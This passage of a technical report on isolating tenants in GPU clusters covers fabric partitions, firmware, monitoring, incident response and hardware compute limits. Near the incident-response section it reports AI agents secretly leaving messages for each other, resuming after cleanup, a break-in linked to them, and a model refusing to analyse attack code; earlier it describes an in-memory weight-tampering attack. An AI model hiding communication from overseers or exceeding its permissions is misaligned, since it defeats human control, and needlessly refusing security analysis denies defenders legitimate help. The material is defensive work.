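| CVE-2026-65118 and CVE-2026-65130 | Apparently command injection and faulty certificate checks | High |
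| Eight others | Various | Medium |

A score of 9.8 normally means that an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without an account or a user's help. A strong administrator password offers no protection against someone who knows the built-in credentials. Security NEXT mentions no attacks and does not say what the credentials give access to. Until an operator knows more, it is safest to assume that this could be anything NICo controls.

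The SQL injection flaw might also affect the fabric. If an attacker could use it to add tenant B's servers to tenant A's partition in NICo's own records, comparing NICo with UFM would not detect the error.

Operators should upgrade NICo to version 2.0 before making any other change to it, and restrict access to its interfaces until then. If an attacker could have reached an older version, operators should also replace the UFM and BMC logins that NICo uses and check its tenant records against another source, such as signed rental orders.

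### How Eclypsium changed a model's answers

In October 2026, Eclypsium demonstrated what an attacker could do to a running model from a BMC or DPU. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) says that NVIDIA was a partner in the work. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that the attacker needs access to a server's DPU or BMC, with certain security protections turned off. From the DPU, the attacker could read and change code and data in the server's memory.

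The researchers changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium as saying that software normally verifies a model before loading it, so the check can miss later changes in memory. The file on disk would still match its signature.

In one example, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that the attack took less than a minute and that users would not notice it. That time presumably excludes getting into the DPU or BMC.

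Eclypsium also warns of less obvious changes. A model that writes software could start to weaken certificate checks or choose unsafe components (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). But Geller reports that the easiest target is the server itself, so an attacker may not need a DPU or BMC.

Eclypsium sells protection against this kind of attack, and NVIDIA had just announced its own security platform, so both companies had something to promote. Still, two independent hardware security experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. The demonstration is consistent with this because it needed protections to be off, so operators have to check that they are on in every server.

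The demonstration provides little evidence about fabric permissions. Eclypsium altered a model that was answering questions, and the published accounts describe no change to a partition, VLAN or M_Key. An attacker with the same access to a training server could probably become root and use its adapters, subject to the same limits as any root user. Altered data could also spread during training without any change in permissions, because servers routinely combine their gradients. Eclypsium did not demonstrate either of these.

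### Which protections to put in place first

An operator who starts with none of these protections should work in this order:

1. **Build a separate management network.** It should connect the BMCs, the DPUs' management ports and the provisioning servers. Each BMC should use its own network port and accept connections only from administrators' machines and the provisioning system. BMCs rarely need to contact one another, and blocking that traffic makes it harder for an intruder to move from one to the next. This comes first because it also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.
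2. **Remove every route from tenants.** The front-end network, the data fabric and the connections inside each server can all lead to management systems, so the operator has to test all of them as root.
3. **Create individual accounts.** Each BMC needs its own random password, because IPMI requires it to store passwords in a form that an intruder can recover. Staff need personal accounts with as few rights as possible. Even a mid-level role can be dangerous. Moore found that firmware registers power control at the "operator" level or below in 24 of 25 product entries and choice of boot device in 25 of 26, though some products may enforce stricter rules.
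4. **Require signed firmware and keep it up to date.** BMCs, DPUs and adapters should reject unsigned images and old versions with known flaws. A valid signature would not have prevented the AMI login bypass, which was a flaw in genuine firmware.
5. **Check each server between tenants.** This takes the most continuing work, but without it one tenant's changes can affect the next.

### Cleaning a server before the next tenant

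Reinstalling the operating system cleans a server's disks but not its BMC, which keeps its firmware, settings and accounts in separate memory. In a 2019 demonstration called Cloudborne, researchers at Eclypsium made a harmless change to the BMC firmware of a rented cloud server, returned the server, and found the change still there when they rented the same machine again. A malicious tenant could have left a backdoor into the next customer's server.

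In 2021, the security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, malware that attackers had hidden in HPE iLO 4 controllers since about 2020 and that could wipe a server's disks. According to Moore, it also faked firmware upgrades and stayed in place. Operators therefore cannot rely on the version number that a compromised BMC reports. They need to read or rewrite the firmware by a method that the BMC does not control.

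When tenant A returns its 8 servers, the operator has to check 8 BMCs, 64 fabric adapters and, with one DPU per server, 8 DPUs. That makes 80 devices with their own firmware, before counting the GPUs and disks. The operator should compare each one's firmware with a trusted copy, remove any accounts A added and restore the startup settings, including Secure Boot. The operator should also make sure that each adapter's SMP firewall is locked and that it has its original GUIDs.

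NVIDIA says that NICo can securely erase a server's solid-state drives in the background. The server should stay out of every tenant's partition and private cloud until the provisioning system receives confirmation that every drive was erased successfully. If any device fails its check, the operator should replace it or keep the server out of service.

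## Testing isolation and responding to unexpected changes

A properly cleaned server can still end up in the wrong partition, so operators need to test isolation before they hand servers to a tenant and keep checking it afterwards, because a repair, an upgrade or a break-in can change it. Tests on rented clusters suggest that some providers do neither.

### What SemiAnalysis found on rented clusters

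SemiAnalysis tests GPU clouds from the customer's side, on small clusters that providers supply. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 providers after tests that ended in September 2025. A cluster of two or four servers, with eight adapters per server, has 16 or 32 endpoints. On "many different providers", the testers could see far more endpoints than that from a supposedly isolated cluster. They blame partition keys that the provider had set wrongly or not at all, but don't say how many providers had the problem.

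The August 2026 article in which Nanos and colleagues described the vCluster flaws reports tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. It also describes two InfiniBand fabrics with wrongly configured keys.

On one fabric, a standard diagnostic tool listed 532 hostnames and endpoints, including other customers', and the testers stopped there. The fabric's default partition key, 0xFFFF, was still active alongside the tenant's own key, and the SA_Key was also wrong. The testers told the provider to delete the default key, but limited membership in the default partition is a safer fix because servers use that partition to reach the subnet manager's services. The provider's marketing team later said its engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. The provider was almost certainly FPT Smart Cloud in Vietnam, because *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan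 and Cheang, 2026) reports the same faults there in November 2025.

On the other fabric, the testers could find 80 nodes, but their own four servers could not ping one another. The provider had not set an M_Key, and explained that it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing the setup.

Nanos and colleagues call the failed pings strange, because they believed that their servers were full members of both their own partition and the default one. But they give the two keys as 0x7001 and 0x7FFF, and both have a top bit of 0, which marks a limited member. If those values came straight from the adapters, the four servers were limited members of both partitions and could not exchange packets in either. (The values might instead be partition numbers, which administrators often write without the top bit.)

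Neither survey supports a failure rate for InfiniBand isolation. Dividing two fabrics by 25 providers gives 8 per cent, but the test that found 532 endpoints took place in November 2025, before the 2026 round. The article also doesn't say how many of the 25 providers use InfiniBand, or whether it describes every failure. The 2025 survey gives a firmer number for container escapes, which its testers achieved at more than a dozen providers that had not yet fixed the NVIDIA Container Toolkit.

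The samples may also be unrepresentative. SemiAnalysis sent providers its criteria in August 2025, and some patched serious flaws just before they handed over their clusters, so ordinary customers may have had worse protection. The rushed cluster without an M_Key suggests that a test cluster can also be less secure than the ones customers get.

SemiAnalysis also has products to sell. The August article promotes its audit tool, and *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) advertises a dashboard for paying subscribers. But the InfiniBand findings are credible, because the testers used standard tools that the providers could run themselves. FPT's marketing team, if the identification is right, twice asked the testers to remove or reword the finding but did not deny it.

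### What a list of endpoints proves

Diagnostic tools such as ibnetdiscover explore the fabric with SMPs, which partitions do not restrict. O'Reilly's *The SMI and Partitions*, a page from an InfiniBand reference book, explains that the part of a device that handles SMPs counts as a member of every partition.

Tenant A could therefore see all of tenant B's adapters even if the partitions worked. If A can list those adapters, A's servers can send SMPs, so the SMP firewall is off or has failed. Other devices must also be answering without an M_Key, which they don't do at protection levels 2 and 3. The list would not show that A can send B an RDMA packet, let alone read B's memory.

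The tool that listed 532 endpoints, saquery, instead sends its queries to the subnet administrator in general management packets. Adapters do check the P_Key on those, as a discussion between Rosenstock and other Linux developers shows. If the testers' adapters held the key 0xFFFF, they were full members of the default partition and could probably have exchanged RDMA packets with other customers. The testers did not try this, so they proved only that the fabric leaked information.

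| Result on one of A's servers | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| ibnetdiscover lists B's adapters | A can send SMPs, and devices answer without an M_Key | That RDMA traffic can cross |
| saquery lists B's adapters | The subnet administrator gives A other tenants' records | That RDMA traffic can cross |
| An RDMA transfer to B succeeds | A partition connects A and B | How the connection arose |
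| ibnetdiscover finds nothing | The fabric blocks or ignores A's SMPs | That the partitions are correct |

The last row matters because an operator could mistake an empty list for proof of isolation. A working SMP firewall hides B's adapters from ibnetdiscover even if somebody has added all 64 to A's partition.

### An acceptance test for tenant A

The operator should run an acceptance test after preparing A's 8 servers and before A receives them. The tester should log in as root, because A will have root.

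Some checks attempt things that should fail, so they need a target the tester is authorised to attack. The operator can set up a test tenant, T, with one spare server and its 8 adapters. The written authorisation should list the servers, switches and hours it covers. It should also require the tester to stop at the first sign of another customer's data, as SemiAnalysis did.

| Check | What the tester does | Result that passes |
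|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Lists devices with SMPs and through the subnet administrator | SMPs get no answer, and the administrator reveals only A's 64 adapters and the services A needs |
| Permitted traffic | Runs an RDMA transfer between each pair of A's adapters | All 2,016 pairs work at the expected speed |
| Forbidden traffic | Tries transfers between A's adapters and T's, in both directions and with every P_Key in the sender's table | All 512 pairs fail, and the drop counters rise |
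| Forbidden configuration changes | Tries to change T's devices without a key, unlock A's SMP firewall and reach the management systems | Every attempt fails, and staff receive an alert |

Testers should send the permitted traffic before the forbidden traffic. If A's adapters cannot reach anything, as with the four servers that could not ping one another, a failed transfer to T is little evidence of isolation.

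The traffic checks are quick. A's 64 adapters can form 32 separate pairs at a time, so covering all 2,016 pairs takes 63 rounds, or 10.5 minutes at 10 seconds a round. The 512 forbidden pairs need 64 rounds of 8 pairs, or about 11 minutes for each P_Key and direction.

A failed transfer is hard to interpret because the sender does not learn why it failed. RDMAmojo (2014), a blog about RDMA programming, explains that an adapter silently drops a packet with the wrong partition key (P_Key) and, if it supports the feature, adds one to a counter. The tester should read the counters before and after each attempt. If the switches also check partitions, the count should rise at the switch port next to the sender, because the packet never reaches the other adapter. If no counter rises, a wrong address or a loose cable may have stopped the transfer, so the failure does not show that isolation works.

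Even a clean result from the test with T covers only 512 of the 61,440 forbidden pairs between A's 64 adapters and the other 960, or about 0.8 per cent. The operator has no right to attack other tenants' servers to test the rest, so it has to read the partition tables of all 1,024 adapters and confirm that only A's 64 hold A's key.

For the configuration check, the tester can send one of T's adapters a request, without the M_Key, to apply a setting it already has. If the adapter accepts the request, it fails the test, but the fabric stays as it was. The tester should also try to open UFM's web page and to reach the BMC from A's server.

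The DPU needs its own check. Nanos and colleagues point out that BlueField DPUs start by default in a mode that trusts the server's administrator, who on bare metal is the tenant. In this mode, root on the server can install a new operating system on the DPU through a private link called RShim. The testers checked only a handful of providers for this link and found at least one server where it was open. NVIDIA's zero-trust mode closes it. If a previous tenant could have used the link, the operator should also reinstall the DPU's software.

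The operator should repeat the acceptance test whenever A's allocation changes and after updating UFM, the switches or the adapters' firmware. If a test would interrupt A's training, the operator can run the forbidden checks between two test tenants and read A's partition tables without sending traffic through A's adapters.

### Finding drift between the records and the fabric

Drift is a difference that develops between what the operator assigned and what the fabric permits. NICo checks for drift by comparing its own records with UFM's, but an intruder in UFM could falsify the data UFM returns. The check is stronger if it also includes the partition tables stored on the adapters and switches themselves. The following table shows what different results could mean for tenant A, which should have 64 adapters.

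| NICo's record | UFM's record | Devices' tables | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 64 | No drift |
| 64 | 65 | 65 | Somebody edited UFM, by mistake or with a stolen login |
| 64 | 64 | 65 | A removal failed, somebody used an M_Key to change a device directly, or an intruder has falsified UFM's answers |
| 64 | 64 | 63 | An adapter has restarted or did not accept an update |
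| 65 | 65 | 65 | NICo's record is wrong, and only A's rental order can show it |

The comparison should cover GUIDs and membership types as well as totals, since an intruder could swap one adapter for another and leave the count at 64. It should also cover fabric-wide settings. NVIDIA's switch documentation describes a command that disables partition support for an entire subnet, and every list might still look correct after someone runs it. Where the subnet manager runs on a switch, its own lists are in partitions.conf, and NVIDIA's driver documentation gives the file's location.

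At protection level 2, reading a device's table requires its M_Key, which also allows changes. The machine that reads the tables therefore needs as much protection as the subnet manager, and it should not run on UFM's server or get its data from UFM's API.

The operator can also run a simpler check that needs no keys. Two spare servers in separate partitions can try to reach each other once a minute. If they succeed, partition enforcement may have failed across the fabric. The test would not reveal a single adapter wrongly included in A's partition, so the operator still needs to read the tables.

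No practical interval between checks is short enough to prevent theft, because one adapter could copy the 200-gigabyte model in under 20 seconds. If an intruder added an adapter to A's partition for 20 seconds and then removed it, a check every 60 seconds would catch the change about one time in three, and a check every five minutes about one time in 15. UFM should therefore send a record of each change to a separate log server whose records UFM's administrators cannot edit.

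There seems to be no published standard for how often to compare the records. A reasonable starting point is to keep NICo's one-minute comparison, read the devices every five minutes and after any subnet manager restart, and check NICo's records against rental orders daily.

Attackers who use AI may leave less time to react. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards disabled. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start, but the quickest run took only 5 hours 18 minutes.

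### Alerts for wrong keys and dropped packets

A few packets with the wrong P_Key just after a partition change probably come from a job still using an old key. Packets with keys that the sender's adapter should not have should trigger a more urgent alert, because they suggest that the adapter's partition table has changed or that somebody controls its firmware.

Staff should investigate the first M_Key violation instead of waiting for a pattern. The cause may be an administrator's diagnostic tool that lacks the key, but if the request came from a tenant's server, the SMP firewall has failed. Alerts should use the violation count rather than the number of log lines, because UFM doesn't log most repeated violations.

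It also helps to monitor the subnet manager itself. If it restarts rapidly in a quiet subnet, NVIDIA advises checking whether all the machines that run it are in the same subnet. A flood of requests or a rogue manager might cause similar trouble, so staff should also check which manager is active and where it is connected.

### When monitoring fails or leaks

An attacker may be able to turn off the monitoring. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter tool publishes GPU readings such as temperature, memory use and errors. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes CVE-2026-47483, a vulnerability rated 8.2 out of 10 for severity that lets anyone who can reach the tool crash it without logging in. The security company Lava reported the vulnerability, and NVIDIA published a bulletin on 28 July 2026.

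Lava found more than 2,000 servers, with over 12,000 GPUs between them, that exposed the exporter to the Internet without requiring a login. The flaw is in a debugging interface that only about a quarter of the servers exposed, so roughly 500 were open to this attack. The provider Voltage Park said its customers had installed all 71 exporters exposed on its network. An operator's own security rules may therefore not cover every exporter in its cluster.

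A crash would not change what the fabric permits, but operators would no longer be able to see what the GPUs were doing. They should follow NVIDIA's bulletin and keep the exporter on a private network. They should also set an alert for missing readings, because a dashboard that shows no errors may have stopped receiving data.

Monitoring can also leak information between tenants. At one provider, Nanos and colleagues opened their dashboard and saw another tenant's machine beside their own four. The provider corrected the display, but the dashboard still used an access key that could read every tenant's records, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. The records included Slurm project names, NVLink traffic and readings from firewalls and switches. The provider should have given each tenant a key that could read only its own records.

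### Responding to a compromised controller

Suppose NICo and UFM both list 64 adapters for tenant A, but the devices' tables show 65. An administrator might want to restart the subnet manager so that it rewrites the tables. That could erase the evidence, and if an intruder controls the manager, the extra adapter may soon return. The following order avoids both problems:

1. Freeze changes. Stop NICo's background task, automatic key rotation and all moves of servers between tenants. Otherwise the background task could restore a false entry.
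2. Preserve the evidence. Copy UFM's disk, logs, partition lists and key files, and use a separate machine to read the partition tables from the devices. Do this before anyone restarts or reprograms a device.
3. Isolate the controller and the extra adapter. Cut UFM off from the management network and disable the adapter's switch port from the switch itself. Before stopping the subnet manager, confirm that the SMP firewalls are on, because M_Key leases can expire while no manager is running. Do not switch to the standby server, which holds copies of the same configuration.
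4. Rebuild the controller on a clean server from a trusted installation image, with current patches. Do not restore UFM's latest backup, which may contain the intruder's changes. A subnet manager that runs on a switch can also reuse stored address assignments. NVIDIA leaves this option off by default, and it should stay off during the rebuild.
5. Replace the keys and logins, including the M_Key seed, the SM_Key, the AM_Key, UFM's tokens and the switches' passwords. The new manager needs the old M_Keys to install new ones, so keep the old key files until every device has accepted its new key. If a device rejects its old key, the intruder may have changed it.
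6. Reprogram the partitions from a trusted record, such as signed rental orders combined with the GUIDs that the manufacturer recorded. Begin with no servers in any tenant's partition and add one tenant at a time.
7. Retest. Run the acceptance test for each tenant before its jobs resume. Correct NICo's records, and only then restart its background task.

The order of steps 4 to 6 matters. An intruder who still controlled the old server could read any new keys created there. If the operator repaired the partitions before replacing the keys, an intruder with the old keys might be able to undo the repair.

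If data is visibly leaving the cluster, the operator should disable the affected ports immediately, even if this loses some evidence. Running jobs can often continue while the manager is down, because switches keep their existing forwarding tables. But nothing will reroute traffic around a broken link until it returns, so operators should practise the rebuild before they need it.

OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows why the retest matters. According to Nanos and colleagues, AI agents in its research environment had been using a package server to leave messages for one another. OpenAI found the messages on 4 July, fixed the flaws it knew about, deleted the messages and resumed training. By 8 July, the agents were leaving messages again, in directory names instead of files.

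The break-in at Hugging Face began the next day, and the company contained it on 13 July. Its staff struggled because the agents kept rebuilding their tools in short-lived environments. The staff tried to analyse the attack with Claude, which refused to help, so they used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. An operator that plans to use AI in an investigation should check beforehand that the model will examine attack code, and should run it on machines the intruder cannot reach.

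## Adding limits that survive a compromised controller

Until operators rebuild a compromised controller, which takes time, the fabric's devices keep following the intruder's instructions. Suppose the intruder controls both NICo and UFM and adds tenant B's 64 adapters to tenant A's partition. The instruction carries the right M_Keys, NICo's records match the devices' tables, and 4,096 cross-tenant pairs can communicate. The damage then depends on protections that the intruder can't change from the controller.

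| Protection | What an attacker needs besides the fabric controller | Cost in speed | Upkeep | Recovery from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people or systems | Enough approvers' keys, or the system that checks approvals | None for traffic, but changes have to wait | Signing keys for every approver | Changes stop if too few approvers can sign |
| Enforcement by a separate DPU | The DPU, or the system that sends it rules | Small if hardware applies the rules | A second set of rules, logins and firmware | The server may lose its network until the DPU works again |
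| Encryption between endpoints | A device that holds the job's keys, or the service that distributes them | Up to a few per cent of computing power without dedicated circuits | Keys and certificates, including those for replaced parts | The affected job restarts with new keys |
| Limits fixed in hardware | Physical access, or a flaw in the hardware | None within the limit, severe beyond it | Little until a tenant's needs change | Someone may have to move cables or replace a whole group of chips |

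### Why it matters who checks the second approval

Under two-person approval, one administrator proposes a change and another has to confirm it. This stops an intruder who has stolen only one login. But if UFM checks for the second approval, an intruder who controls UFM can skip the check. To prevent this, the adapters and switches would have to check both approvals themselves, and InfiniBand gives them no way to do so. A device accepts any change that carries its M_Key, regardless of how many people approved it.

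*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a suitable check for firmware on AI chips. A security processor computes a fingerprint of the new firmware and checks each signature against it. It ignores unknown signers and duplicates, and accepts the update only if at least *k* of the *n* authorised signers have signed. If adapters checked partition lists this way, UFM could deliver a list but not forge one. No current adapter seems to offer this.

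The choice of *k* and *n* affects recovery as well as security. Suppose each signer has a 5 per cent chance each year of having their key stolen and a separate 5 per cent chance of losing it.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can approve changes | Chance that the operator cannot |
|---|---|---|
| One signer's | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two signers' | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three signers' | 0.73% | 0.73% |

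Requiring two of three signatures is the best trade-off here, but only if the signers are independent. Two administrators who sign on the same laptop offer little more protection than one.

People can't confirm every routine change, because NICo adds and removes adapters automatically. Instead, the rental system and tenant A could each sign the list of A's 64 GUIDs, and people would approve only the exceptions. One approval should be enough to remove an adapter in an emergency, since a removal can stop a job but gives nobody new access.

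Nobody seems to have published a study of two-party approval for ordinary fabric changes. Existing research considers requiring several governments or companies to approve entire training runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates that idea "speculative", the lowest of four grades, because no prototype exists. It is also unclear what should happen if a signatory doesn't respond. For a fabric, the obvious answer is to keep the existing configuration.

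### What NVIDIA's Scale-In design adds

A DPU can limit a compromised UFM if the DPU gets its rules from another source. But DPUs have usually filtered only the front-end network, so training traffic passes through other adapters, where those rules don't apply. NVIDIA's Scale-In design is meant to close that gap. *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) dates the design to August 2026.

NVIDIA's post on Scale-In describes how its Vera Rubin servers apply rules to training traffic. A BlueField-4 DPU handles front-end traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second, while ConnectX-9 adapters carry training traffic over four paths of 1.6 terabits per second each. The training traffic could be eight times what the DPU can carry, so it bypasses the DPU. A system called Astra lets the DPU install rules in the adapters and monitor them, and the adapters apply the rules to each packet. The tenant's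 operating system does not manage the adapters, so a tenant with root access should be unable to change the rules.

In a separate post on BlueField security, NVIDIA says that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the DPU's policies, even from a compromised host. This claim is too strong, given the Secure Boot bypass that Lyakhov and Michael demonstrated on BlueField-3. It also doesn't cover a compromised controller. NVIDIA's software for managing DPUs runs on Kubernetes and can configure and update every DPU in the cluster, so an intruder who controlled that software could presumably send a harmful rule to all of them.

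Scale-In therefore helps against a compromised UFM only if different people, with different logins, run the DPU management system. NVIDIA instead promotes a single policy model for both networks. This is convenient and reduces mismatches between the networks, but one bad policy could affect both.

No independent security test of Scale-In seems to have been published. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports on NVIDIA's own talk and live demonstration, where NVIDIA said that giving each adapter its own processor, memory and management connection would use four times as much power as BlueField-4. The October demonstration that Garland describes wasn't independent either, because NVIDIA was a partner in it.

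An operator can test these limits with two test tenants. First, a tester with root on one tenant's server tries to change the adapters' rules. Then the tester tries to merge the two tenants through the DPU management system, to see whether anything blocks the change. The operator should also find out whether the adapters keep their last rules, block everything or allow everything when the DPU fails. NVIDIA's post does not cover this.

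### How encryption protects traffic in the wrong partition

Encryption between endpoints works in five steps:

1. Each endpoint, which may be a GPU, a CPU or an adapter, receives a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that others can look up.
2. The endpoints verify each other's identity and use these keys to agree on a session key, which is used only for this job.
3. The sender generates a stream of numbers from the session key and a counter, and combines the stream with the data. It also computes a tag that depends on the encrypted data.
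4. The fabric delivers the packet. Switches can read its address but not its contents.
5. The receiver checks the tag, rejects forged or altered packets, and decrypts the rest.

AES-GCM, a common method of this kind, adds very little delay because hardware can prepare the stream before the data arrives. But an endpoint must never reuse a counter value with the same key. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single repetition could let an attacker work out the key.

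If A's endpoints hold the session keys and UFM does not, the intruder gains much less from the bad partition. B's adapters may receive A's packets but can't read them, and A's endpoints reject anything B forges. The intruder can still see which adapters communicate and how much they send, and can block or delay their traffic.

Encryption conflicts with SHARP because switches can't add up gradients they can't read. Petrie and Aarne would give the switches keys as well. An attacker who took over one of those switches could then read the data, so an operator has to weigh SHARP's speed against having to trust more devices.

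They estimate that AES-GCM takes about 75 operations per byte. At that rate, an H100 GPU would use about 3 per cent of its computing power to encrypt all its NVLink traffic at 900 gigabytes per second, and about 0.5 per cent to encrypt its traffic over PCIe, the connection to the CPU and the wider network. (Their printed formula for PCIe uses the wrong data rate, but the result is right for 128 gigabytes per second.) If dedicated circuits did the encryption instead, the GPU could keep that computing power for training.

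### Which products encrypt and who holds the keys

Public documentation on encryption is uneven, and the information on NVLink is old.

| Connection | Is encryption documented? | Who manages the keys |
|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU to CPU, over PCIe | Yes, for confidential computing on one GPU | A protected environment on the CPU, which the operating system cannot read |
| ConnectX-9 adapters under Astra | Yes, but NVIDIA's post does not name the protocol | Astra, which the cloud provider controls |
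| Standard RoCE | Not part of the protocol | No one, unless other software adds encryption |
| Standard InfiniBand | No, because its keys are only access tokens | No one |
| NVLink | NVIDIA had suggested it for Blackwell GPUs by April 2025, but without public details | Not public at that time |

The table does not rule out newer NVLink encryption. In April 2026, Ansari still described confidential computing across several GPUs as unavailable, but based this on earlier research. A buyer should ask for documentation that covers the exact GPU, switch and software version, and check whether the encryption is on by default.

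It also matters who distributes the keys. NVIDIA says Astra synchronises keys and policies across the front-end and training networks. This could protect A from a compromised UFM, but an intruder in Astra might be able to give A's keys to B. A tenant that wants protection from its provider's control systems has to create the session keys itself, on hardware that the provider cannot read.

### Limits built into cables and chips

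Cabling is the simplest hardware limit, and operators can use it today. Tenant A's 8 servers fit under two first-layer switches. If those switches connect only to each other, no partition setting can give tenant B a path to tenant A over the training fabric.

The drawback is inflexibility. A cannot add a ninth server until someone moves cables, and if one of A's two switches fails, no other can take over. A also needs its own subnet manager, because the cluster's main one can no longer reach A's adapters.

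Some researchers propose building similar limits into AI chips so governments could verify or restrict large training runs. A limit on the number of linked chips could prevent such runs without affecting smaller jobs.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of such a limit. In a fixed pod, each chip has fast links only to a preset group of other chips and a slow connection to everything else. The chips check the group for unauthorised changes and stop working if they find any. With an adjustable cap, each chip verifies the identity of the chips it connects to and limits their number. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can raise the cap.

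One proposal, which began with a request for comment from the US export control agency, would limit a chip's communication outside its pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. An H100's NVLink is about 900 times faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that pod limits on the order of a hundred chips may be effective. The aim is to make large training runs about 100 times slower while still letting prompts and answers pass between pods.

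A fixed pod would still limit connections if UFM were compromised, because the chips themselves would reject any extra ones. But chips fail regularly in large clusters, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can securely update a pod's membership to replace them. If someone can, whoever authorises the update becomes another controller that an attacker could target.

Operators can't buy such chips yet. Ansari rates chip-level limits "speculative", but thinks the surrounding infrastructure could limit cluster size in the near term. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that most proposals for hardware enforcement are still policy ideas, not designs that engineers could build. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once a manufacturer started work, chips with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development.

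### How encrypted cluster formation works

Encryption can also limit a cluster's size, because a chip without the right key can't use the data it receives. Petrie and Aarne propose this as part of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the system's two main parts, a "guarantee processor" that checks how a chip is used and a tamper-proof enclosure around the processor and the chip. In the version relevant here, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a component that the guarantee processor controls, possibly the network adapter.

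The protocol starts with approval:

1. Someone declares which devices may send data to which others, using a unique identifier for each device.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this plan and lists the devices it needs to send to.
3. It asks an outside approval service for permission. The service returns a certificate, which may limit bandwidth or time, and the recipients' public keys.

Key exchange comes next:

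4. Each guarantee processor creates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key and sends the copies out.
6. The recipients decrypt their copies and can check that the sender has approval.

Data transfer can then begin:

7. Each recipient loads the session key into its decryption circuit. The sender can now encrypt each message once for all its recipients.

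UFM never handles the session keys, but an intruder in the approval service might obtain them by sending out a false public key. A decentralised version skips approval and looks up public keys in a local table, normally supplied by the chip's manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production could publish its own table, so that others could compare the tables. Devices that use the approval service could also check the public keys it sends against these tables.

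Petrie and Aarne acknowledge a weakness in using one session key per sender. If all 64 of tenant A's devices communicate with one another, they need only 64 session keys, rather than 2,016 with one per pair, but each device must hold the keys of the other 63. One compromised device could therefore impersonate any of the others and decrypt any of their packets it obtained. An intruder who also controlled the fabric might be able to supply those packets.

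Each sender could occasionally sign a summary of its earlier messages with a private key that no other device has. This would expose impersonation but would not stop a compromised device from reading the data.

### Tampering, slower links and captured authorities

Tampering is a serious problem because the chips' owner may have a reason to defeat the limits and years of physical access. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably break even the best current enclosures, but argue that verification only requires detecting tampering, which seals, cameras and inspections can help with. Ansari takes a similar view and compares the task to nuclear inspections. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip, so that disabling one would not be enough. Using Ansari's figures of 10,000 circuits with 40,000 transistors each,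 they would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

However, an attacker may need to alter only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could act as a bridge, carrying averaged gradients between pods that are supposed to be separate. Factory checks are unlikely to catch them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest thoroughly testing one finished device in 1,000. That gives a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one device in a compromised batch of 1,000, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance of catching any of five bridges. Inspectors would have to look for bridges in the data centre.

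**Training over slower links** could make pod limits less useful even if nobody tampers with a chip. If two pods need to exchange 200 gigabytes of gradients for the 100-billion-parameter model, the exchange takes 200 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second. Doing this after every step would make training impractically slow, but doing it once every 500 steps reduces the average delay to 0.4 seconds per step. If the limit applies to each chip separately, a pod of 64 chips could share the work and finish an exchange in about 3 seconds.

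How well the model learns with so few exchanges depends on the training method, and those methods are improving. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore calls the long-term value of fixed pods "increasingly questionable". O'Gara and colleagues agree that better distributed training would weaken limits on cluster size, but expect it to have less effect on chip licences and location checks.

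Petrie and Aarne suggest counting the computation instead of the chips. Each message would carry a record of the operations that contributed to it, so splitting a job between pods would not hide its total size. The system could also delay data from outside. If a rule capped each run at 10^26 operations and imposed a three-month wait before the next run could use its results, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs and nine waits, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and arrive at 30 months.)

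Whoever captures the approval authority could turn these controls against the people they are meant to protect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that governments could use hardware controls to monitor legitimate research, suppress competitors or deny computing power for political reasons. It recommends requiring several countries to authorise any enforcement and making the technical standards open.

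Aarne and Petrie offer a similar answer. Changes to the rules would need the consent of several states, so no single government could impose new ones. But a licence from any one of a group of major states would keep a chip running, so shutting it down would require all of them to refuse. Small clusters could also keep a basic level of computing that no authority could take away.

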